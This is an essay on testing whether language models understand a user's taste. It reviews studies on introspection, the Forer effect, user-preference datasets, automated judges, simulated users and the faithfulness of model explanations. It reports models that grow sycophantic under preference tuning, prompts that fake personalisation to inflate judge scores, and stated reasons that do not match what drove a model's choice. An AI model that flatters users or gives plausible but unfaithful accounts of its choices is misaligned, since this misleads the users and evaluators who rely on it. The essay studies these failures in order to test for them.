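Researchers can test how many of a user's choices a model predicts, but few users would compare 40 condolence letters for such a test. It is much easier to ask users what they like and why, check whether an answer pleases them, or have another language model score it. Developers rely on all three methods, but each can make a model seem to understand a user better than it does.

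### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

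Another of their experiments is closer to judging a letter. They gave 152 students an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the episode, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have added to the impact.

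Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by working out what could plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering how they reached it. To do this, they use theories from their culture or their own experience. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson point out that outsiders who had only read about an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. People's reports can still be accurate, because plausible theories are often true.

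*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review of earlier studies as selective and incomplete, and argues that participants in their new experiments may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to want.

 

Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded part of this. The passers-by, for instance, may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Agreement between participants and outsiders also doesn't prove that participants lack insight, since both could be right. In these experiments, though, they often agreed on a wrong answer.

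This makes it risky to treat the user's own explanation as confirmation of the perceptive paragraph. The model wrote that for her, warmth comes from a remembered detail. Suppose she picks a letter containing such a detail and says that this is why she liked it. Many readers would find that reason plausible, and the model learned from text full of plausible reasons. She and the model could therefore agree and both be wrong, if she actually chose the letter because it was shorter or because she read it last.

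### What 1,396 people said they wanted

Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared what people said they wanted from AI with how they rated its answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Each participant then held about six conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

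The result depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. People who said they cared more about a quality rewarded it more when the researchers measured it by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. This did not happen when they used features of the text, such as counting numbers and names to judge how factual an answer was. The effect was small, since a difference of one standard deviation in stated priority changed a quality's weight by less than one rating point. But it suggests that the stated priorities partly reflected what people valued in the answers.

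The survey had no question about length, which had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than average for its conversation scored 5.6 points higher. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even in later conversations. By extrapolation, someone who asked for a shorter answer every time would give length roughly no weight, but few participants were nearly that consistent.

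"Plain, warm prose" resembles the abstract priorities, while "keep it to two paragraphs" resembles the requests about length. The second phrase may better predict what the user will choose, but only on length.

Neither kind of statement improved prediction much. The pooled baseline ranked two answers in the order a participant preferred 65.8% of the time. The most useful kinds of personal information were the participant's written feedback on other conversations and which models the participant had tended to favour. Each added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770 pairs. A better pooled model added 1.11 points without any personal information, and adding demographic details made the predictions slightly worse.

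The participants did have lasting tastes. The weight they gave to length varied so much that, if the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven preferred shorter answers. But the weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half. Six conversations were too few to show what a particular person liked, so the tiny gain is weak evidence of what an assistant could learn over months.

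### When do people want help with an email?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people 15 pairs of email scenarios and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Effort predicted people's choices best, and urgency had no overall effect. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

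The paper calls this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06, only slightly ahead of effort at 2.18. Urgency could also have mattered to many participants without showing up in the average, if some wanted more help with urgent emails and others wanted less.

The paper also reports that participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave after each choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. The reflections covered nearly three times as many themes as the immediate reasons, so urgency's share of all the themes mentioned rose only from about 20% to 24%. The jump to 66% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that participants were relying on a plausible theory instead of memory.

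A rule that weighted the factors as participants had ranked them predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule that weighted them by their influence on choices predicted 61.3%. But the best and worst rules differed by only 27 choices, and nobody in the study received help with a real email.

### One description for 39 students

People cannot always explain what they like, and they can also mistake a generic description for an accurate account of themselves. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a questionnaire about their interests and, a week later, a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics,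 from 0 to 5. The average was 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4.

Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. Many of the statements were true of the students, so believing them was not simply foolish, but they were also true of nearly everyone else.

The likelihood ratio shows how little the students' agreement proved. Of the 39 students, 38 (97%) accepted the statement "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which Forer had written without knowing anything about them. Even if students always agreed with a psychologist who knew them well, the ratio would be only 100/97, or about 1.03. Only 12 accepted a riskier statement, that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic, so agreement with that one could have a ratio of up to 39/12, or about 3.3.

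Hardly anyone who asks for plain prose would deny the statement that they distrust ornament. Forer concluded that a method deserves confidence only if it makes a variety of correct predictions that differ from one client to another. He also warned that overall verdicts mislead more than judgements of single statements. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire behind it 4.

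Forer did not give anyone a genuine description, so his demonstration doesn't show that people can never tell one from a generic description. But the effect also appears with AI. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people judged fictitious AI predictions about themselves to be more valid, personalised and useful when the predictions were positive. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined Chinese social media posts about fortune-telling with the chatbot DeepSeek. Many users called the readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this partly to the Forer effect and partly to people being more eager to post about astonishing successes than dull failures. Testimonials about how well an assistant understands its users have the same bias.

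### Four models, compared blind

A fairer test lets people compare a personalised model with others without knowing which is which. In *PRISM-X*, Hannah Rose Kirk and her co-authors ran such a test with 530 people who had given ratings for PRISM two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models at once, on four occasions. The first was a generic Llama model. The second was the same model after preference tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same tuning plus a code for each participant, learned from that person's ratings. The fourth had no extra tuning but received a written description of the participant.

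The table shows how often participants made each model's opening reply their first choice, where chance is 25%. It also shows each model's average rating after the whole conversation compared with the generic model's, on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Opening reply chosen | Rating against generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings only | 28.5% | +4.3 |
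| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the best model's advantage over the generic one therefore came from learning what people in general liked. Learning what each individual liked added about 1.5 points. This gain was statistically significant in the ratings, but not when participants ranked the models after talking to them.

Participants also picked the opening reply that felt most personalised. The models finished in the same order, so participants judged the model given a written description of them to be less personalised than the generic model, which had no information about them. Their pick matched the reply they liked best in 79% of cases, when about 26% would be expected if the two judgements were unrelated.

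Users may have felt that a reply was personal because they liked it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and insisted that it had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had made the accent irritating. The description may also have been of little use to the fourth model, which was small and wrote the shortest replies. Either way, a user's sense that a reply suits her in particular is poor evidence that the model used any information about her.

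### Pleasing the user and serving her

In *PRISM-X*, tuning also raised the models' sycophancy by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, as scored by GPT-5.4. It raised attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.6 points and specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, by 0.5. Participants favoured all three, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the replies.

Multiplying each increase by its link with ratings suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points and sycophancy only about 1.1. This rough estimate is based on correlations and an automated judge's scores. The researchers checked that GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when it repeated the task, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

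Other evidence suggests that people reward sycophancy even when it does them some harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, although the answers made them less inclined to act considerately towards others. People may also notice only part of how a chatbot adapts to them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots moved towards participants' opinions during a discussion by much more than participants perceived. Participants rated personalised and standard chatbots as about equally sycophantic.

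People can also come to think well of an assistant without any personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long survey about the participant, and a control group's had neither. People in the first two groups felt, by a fairly large margin, that the chatbot knew more about them. But they did not find it more useful, competent or appropriate than the control group did, or feel closer to it.

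Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to their chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful. A user who says after a week that her assistant is getting to know her may therefore only be getting used to it. The participants were better than those in *PRISM-X* at telling personalised chatbots from the others, perhaps because a chatbot that mentions your sister's wedding is easy to recognise. But a chatbot can remember the wedding without knowing which sentences you would find gushing.

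### An automated judge for every user

Automated judges are cheap, and they don't get used to an assistant or respond to its flattery as a user might. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language processing. All 31 tested their methods without live users, 17 of them with automated judges. Only two also ran studies with the systems' intended users.

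The researchers then built MyScholarQA, which writes reports on scientific literature. It reads papers chosen by the user, infers a profile of the user's research interests and style, and proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a favourite method. They first tested it on invented users, each based on a real author's papers. An automated judge rated 97% of the claims in the best model's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. In another test, a judge that was given the profile chose the tailored proposals over generic ones more than 90% of the time.

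Five real users in an early trial were less impressed, liking about 60% of both the tailored and the generic proposals. The judge checked whether a proposal matched the profile, which is easier than telling whether the person wanted it.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automated scores had missed. Profiles used the wrong technical terms for someone's field or treated a habit from one paper as a general trait. Some described a person as "X, not Y" when the opposite was true. Proposals were often so narrow that they would have excluded useful material, and reports were often too vague.

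The researchers also tested whether automated judges could catch these errors when told what to look for. Four models received a definition of each error, six examples and the same material as the user, then predicted whether the user was satisfied. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that.

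This is a serious failure for a tool that researchers use in place of users, but the test was also hard. One of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked output. The study had only about 280 complaints, divided among many kinds of error, so it could have missed a modest ability. Nobody checked whether users would give the same verdicts a second time, and any inconsistency in those verdicts limits how well a judge can match them. A judge trained on many more complaints might do better.

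The Forer effect could also distort the users' verdicts. But the interviews followed Forer's advice by asking about specific claims, and a person is usually a good judge of which technical terms belong to her field. She would be a less reliable judge of whether a profile "gets" her.

### People who are not there

A language model can also play the user instead of only scoring answers. *PRISM-X* repeated its whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. On average, these simulated users ranked the four models much as people did, which would be useful to a developer who only wanted to know which model was most popular. However, a close match is fairly easy to get with only four models to rank.

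They were much worse at predicting what particular people preferred. When GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, it was right 32% of the time. Always naming the most popular model might have done about as well, since that model won 31.8% of the choices between opening replies. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

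Position affected the simulated users even more than the passers-by in the stocking study. In their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the model that appeared first as the best 45% of the time and the one that appeared last only 7% of the time. The real participants slightly preferred the last position. They also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while the simulated users favoured safe topics such as remote work. On a scale from 1 to 10, the simulated users scored 3.4 for sycophancy towards the assistant, and people scored 1.2. Good performance with simulated users this agreeable doesn't show that an assistant can handle a person who types half a sentence and is annoyed by the reply.

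*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that people and simulated users edit text differently. Both revised AI summaries for an audience such as children or managers, while a program tried to learn from their edits. Two learning methods improved after a single edit by a simulated user, then stopped improving. With real people, only one method had improved significantly by the end, and the people using it had mostly deleted sentences. Simulated users' versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's.

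The comparison of methods is uncertain because only 30 people remained after the researchers excluded those who rushed or made no changes to the first summary. The difference in length is clearer. An assistant trained on simulated edits to condolence letters might learn to expect elaborate rewriting from a user who would only cross out a phrase.

Both studies used GPT-4o to simulate the users. It is now an old model, and newer models or ones trained specifically to imitate users may do better. Developers would still need real people to find out whether they do.

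### What would the right answer be?

All of this assumes that the user already has a preference. According to research cited by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and they can give reasons for choices they never made. The user with the condolence letter may not have considered whether to mention the husband's illness until a draft mentioned it, in which case there was no earlier preference for the model to know.

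*PRISM-X* suggests that broad preferences are more stable than particular ones. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. Yet within a single sitting, the option they rated highest often wasn't the one they ranked first. The difference may be partly because it is easy to keep agreeing with a general statement, as Forer's students showed.

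A prediction can still be correct when the preference depends on how someone asks. Suppose a user likes a long letter when she reads it by itself but prefers a shorter one when she sees the two side by side. A model that predicts both reactions has more functional understanding of her than one that picks a single favourite. If her choice changes whenever the letters swap places, the correct prediction is that she has no firm preference between them.

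A model's description of what a user wants can also change what the user wants. One early user of MyScholarQA said of the profile, "It captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed." The profile may have described something the user already had in mind, or the user may have adopted the description on reading it. Similarly, the user who reads that warmth comes from a remembered detail may start choosing letters with remembered details. Her later choices would not show that the model had known her taste when it wrote the paragraph, even if she was glad of the influence, as a writer might be glad of a good editor's.

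A different problem arises when her preference is clear but works against her. Suppose she writes the letter herself and asks the assistant whether it is good. The letter is mostly about her own sadness, but the assistant praises it, and she is delighted. Her approval is sincere, but she wanted to comfort the widow, and she would probably have wanted to know that the letter might not do so. By that standard the praise was a mistake, even if she never finds out.

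The standard is still hers, because it comes from what she was trying to do. Letting an assistant or its developer decide what is good for her regardless of her aims would be dangerous, since they could then dismiss any complaint as a failure to see her own interests. Asking her again a week later, or after the widow has replied, would be a better check than asking while she is enjoying the compliment. Neither check is perfect, because people tend to be polite about condolence letters.

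A user's complaints are usually more informative than their praise. A system can win praise by flattering everyone, but if it often writes sentences that a user finds false or embarrassing, it probably doesn't understand that user's taste.

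## How can a model's talk about taste be put to the test?

The user can treat the model's perceptive-sounding paragraph about her taste as a hypothesis, since her pleasure in reading it doesn't show that it is accurate. If the paragraph is right, it should help predict which letters she chooses. If the model also uses the paragraph when writing, changing it should change the letters the model produces.

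### Claims that could be wrong

Like most of the statements in Forer's sketch, "she distrusts ornament" is too safe a guess to be much of a test. *Divination by Prompt* points out that people who consult fortune-telling chatbots fit general statements to their own circumstances. A user can do the same with a description of her taste.

She should therefore ask for claims she could easily prove wrong. The model might predict that she will cross out "at peace" but keep "I miss him", or that she will choose a long sentence about the husband's bad jokes over a short one about his kindness. The model should also name something most people would like but she wouldn't. A friend could keep the predictions from her until she has chosen, because reading them might change what she wants.

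### Ten pairs of letters

Suppose the friend prepares ten pairs of condolence letters, with the same facts and similar lengths, in random order. In a new conversation, the model sees only the letters and its own description of her, and predicts her choice in each pair. It gets 8 out of 10 right.

If a predictor is right with probability p each time, and the pairs are independent, the probability of exactly 8 correct predictions is

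45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)²,

where 45 is the number of ways to pick the two misses. For a model that tracks her taste and is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.302. For guessing, it gives 0.044. The result is therefore about 6.9 times as probable if the model tracks her taste, and this likelihood ratio raises even odds to about 87%.

That assumes she settled on 80% accuracy before seeing the result. If she had treated every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely, the ratio would be about 4, and even odds would rise to a probability of 80%.

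Guessing is also easy to beat. Suppose a pooled baseline already gets 7 of the 10 right. The table compares guessing with this baseline, assuming the baseline is 70% accurate.

| Rival explanation | Probability of 8 out of 10 | Likelihood ratio | Even odds rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (50% accurate) | 0.044 | 6.9 | 87% |
| Pooled baseline (70% accurate) | 0.233 | 1.3 | 56% |

She would need about 75 pairs, with 60 correct predictions, to get back to 87% against the pooled baseline. That means reading 150 condolence letters, which few people would do for a test.

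She can save effort by using only pairs on which the description and the pooled baseline disagree. If people choose the popular letter 70% of the time, a description with no accurate information specific to her should be right in only 30% of these pairs. If a good description would be right in 60% of them, six correct predictions out of ten would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.8, almost the same as eight out of ten when the alternative is guessing.

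### Somebody else's description

The friend can repeat the test with a description of another user. If that one predicts her choices equally well, the original contained nothing useful that was specific to her. *Textual User Taste* (2026) applies this control to written profiles of people's taste in music. A language model is given the listener's own profile, a random user's profile or no profile, and ranks five tracks, one of which the listener later played.

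Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that a random user can make the control too easy to pass. Their system sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history. They then replaced the history.

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and wording | 78.4% |
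| None (a model trained without histories) | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Most of the ten-point gap between the first and last rows, which could be mistaken for knowledge of the user, arises because a history about the wrong subjects is worse than no history. With the matched articles, the gap shrinks to about one point. For users who were not in the training data, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, which could be chance. Sorting news is not a matter of taste, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to letters, but the flaw in the control would still apply.

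For the condolence letter, a fair test therefore compares the model's description of the user's taste with its description of another user who also asked for "plain, warm prose". If both predict her choices equally well, the model has described what the phrase usually means rather than her particular taste.

An automated judge needs the same control. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a judge that knew nothing about the user favoured the reply written without a user profile in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8% when the judge saw the user's true profile. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed only 57% of the shift, so some of the shift may have come from showing the judge any profile at all.

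*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Models predicted how a person would judge answers, using examples of either that person's judgements or other people's. The person's own examples had almost no advantage when there was only one, but the advantage grew with more examples. Predictions were better with the person's own examples for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. We would expect this pattern if the models were learning about individuals.

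### Tastes that no stereotype predicts

*Reading Between the Prompts* found that, for some demographic groups, some models kept inferring a user's identity from stereotyped content even after the user had stated a different identity. A good test therefore includes users whose tastes don't fit the stereotype.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) went further with *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping), a benchmark they released in May 2026 that makes the link between users and tastes arbitrary. Its simulated users differ in ten traits that show in how they write, such as being enthusiastic or anxious. Replies differ in ten properties, such as being persuasive or gentle. A hidden random table, C, determines which traits go with which preferences. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies, and in the next they might dislike gentle ones.

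If the list a records a user's traits, her preferences are p = Ca. An automated judge gives a reply a score Jⱼ for each property j, and the reply's reward is

p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + … + p₁₀J₁₀.

Each entry of C is equally likely to be positive or negative. If a system ignores the user's history, its replies are independent of C, so its average reward across runs is zero. If the judge is too generous and gives every reply 8 out of 10 for gentleness, those points count in favour of the reply when the user likes gentleness and against it when she dislikes it, so they cancel out.

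The balancing in APM's score protects against a trick that fools ordinary automated judges. The researchers told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about anyone. A judge's average rating for personalisation rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the effect but did not remove it. A score balanced in the same way hardly changed, moving from 5.5 to 5.4.

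The table shows how many times each method beat an ordinary, unpersonalised reply for every time it lost.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve examples from similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieve summaries of similar users' preferences | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Soft prompt (the user's history compressed into numbers) | 1.00 | not tested |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the correct preference supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

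In routing, a separate classifier reads the user's messages and picks a style instruction, such as one to be persuasive. When the classifier read two messages per user, routing on Qwen won about 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. With four messages, its ratio of wins to losses rose from 1.79 to 2.21. The gap between the last two rows suggests that working out the preference was harder than acting on it.

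Besides using simulated users, APM has a limit that matters for the condolence letter: it doesn't test whether a system can detect that one enthusiastic user differs from the rest. The systems first learned from feedback by 4,000 other simulated users, and a new user's tastes followed entirely from her traits. Routing could therefore succeed by identifying her type and applying what the system had learned about it. APM rules out help from the stereotypes a language model brings with it, but what the system learns about each type is still a stereotype, though an accurate one based on evidence.

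### What she crosses out

People correct drafts anyway, so their edits provide evidence about their taste without extra work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits. In each round, an assistant writes a text, the user edits it, and the assistant is scored on the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, where fewer is better.

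CIPHER prompts GPT-4 to describe a preference that would explain each substantial edit the user makes, for example "bullet points". It stores the description and reuses it when a similar document comes up. GPT-4 also played the user, following hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

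The researchers also checked whether each description was closer to the user's true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document. For summaries, the version of the assistant whose writing needed the least editing gave descriptions that passed 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For emails, the equivalent version passed only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while versions whose emails needed more editing passed 44% to 49% of the time. Results varied a lot between runs, but the assistant that writes the best emails may not be the best at describing what the user likes.

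Gröner and Chiou saw the reverse when real people did the editing. The model's note that a user had "shortened the summary significantly" was correct, but its later summaries were no shorter. The note didn't include the original and final lengths. A note such as "She cuts letters from 200 words to 90" would be more useful and easier to prove wrong.

Before the user edits her next letter, the assistant could list the phrases it predicts she will delete. Her deletions would test its description of her taste without giving her extra work, though she may leave a phrase in only because she is tired.

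### When the preference changes

If the description shapes the letters, changing it should change the relevant parts of the letters and leave the rest the same. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) explains why researchers have to check both. It reverses a simulated person's attitude to risk, then asks about a risky sales decision and the colour of a phone case. The reversal should change the sales decision but not the colour. A stable colour choice isn't enough by itself, because a model that ignored the person's attitude to risk would also keep the colour the same.

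In the user's case, the friend could replace "plain" with "ornate" in the description. The new letter should have more elaborate sentences but still be warm and mention how the husband brought in her bins.

Models have more trouble noticing a change that nobody has stated. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who talk to an assistant for six months. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model must choose the best of five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the five suits the old preference.

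The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly, but the effect was modest, with the outdated reply making up 29% of wrong answers on average instead of 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most errors had some other cause.

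A smaller test with newer models isolates the problem better. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra got 27% of 200 questions about changed preferences right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58%. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively, when one sentence stating the change was added. When three human annotators read the user's remarks about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

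Some reluctance to update is sensible, though. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks, and only 17.5% of the events they had planned were followed by large changes in several related preferences. A model that revised its picture of a user after every life event would usually be wrong.

### Asking when the answer is unknown

A model that is unsure whether a preference still holds can ask the user instead of acting on it. To study this choice, Dey, Das and colleagues collected about 1,500 human judgements on 500 dialogues for *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (October 2026). When a preference was well established, people chose the reply that simply acted on it in 90% of cases. When the evidence was uncertain, they did so in only 8.5% of cases, and mostly preferred a reply that asked for information, checked the preference or offered options.

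Eight models then wrote their own replies. People found their main strategy acceptable 83% of the time for established preferences, 48% for revised ones and 37% for uncertain ones. Under uncertainty, three of the five strategies were acceptable, so picking one at random would have scored 60%. The models did worse because they strongly tended to act on the old preference.

The models could often recognise a better reply. Given four replies to an uncertain case, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out 95% of the time. As in PrefEval, the models had abilities that they didn't use without help. In four open models, probes could read from the activations whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, but removing that signal barely affected which strategy the models used. Training designed to connect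 the signal to the strategy gave these models an average score of 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for the best ordinary training.

The 37% figure may be too harsh, because the researchers scored each reply by its dominant strategy. A reply that acted on the old preference and also asked a question could count as a failure, even though a user who wants a short letter may prefer a draft with a question attached.

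Her test should include something her description leaves open, such as whether to mention the husband's illness. A good assistant would ask, or offer both versions. The test should also include points she has already settled, because an assistant that asks about everything does not show that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

If an assistant explains that it chose a draft because the user values remembered details, it is making a claim about how it made its choice as well as about the user. The user may well value such details even if they had nothing to do with the choice.

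Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by asking whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Their score is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other language models, acting as observers, then predict its answer for a patient who differs from the first in one or two respects. If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

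The explanations of all 18 models helped, scoring from 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than those from other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' plausible explanations still scored about nine tenths as well, which is similar to what Nisbett and Wilson found in their experiments with people.

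Other studies have had mixed results. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that a model's explanation can be plausible without mentioning what most affected its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits would change their answers, and found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) also found that larger models' explanations were more faithful, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

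Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models more directly. When a model rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one of three set-ups, but not the other two, this changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

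*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, partly because the models' answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this variation mattered for two models. For Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a score of 78%, while its explanations scored 36%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

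The friend can adapt Rastogi's method to test taste in prose, although none of this research concerned it. If the assistant says it chose a draft for its remembered detail, she moves the detail to the other draft and asks again in a new conversation. She repeats this with several pairs of drafts, showing each pair in both orders. If the assistant keeps choosing the draft that has lost the detail, its stated reason probably had little to do with its choice.

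### The kind of understanding a pass would support

Suppose the model predicts the user's choices where she differs from most people, and predicts them better when given the description of her taste than when given a description of someone else who likes plain prose. Suppose also that the letters it writes change when the description changes, and that it asks about the illness. Together, these results would be strong evidence of functional understanding.

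It would not establish felt or semantic understanding, because Searle's man could pass every stage without either.

The evidence would also be strongest for condolence letters, because she was choosing between those, so a model that passed might still misjudge the puns in her birthday cards.
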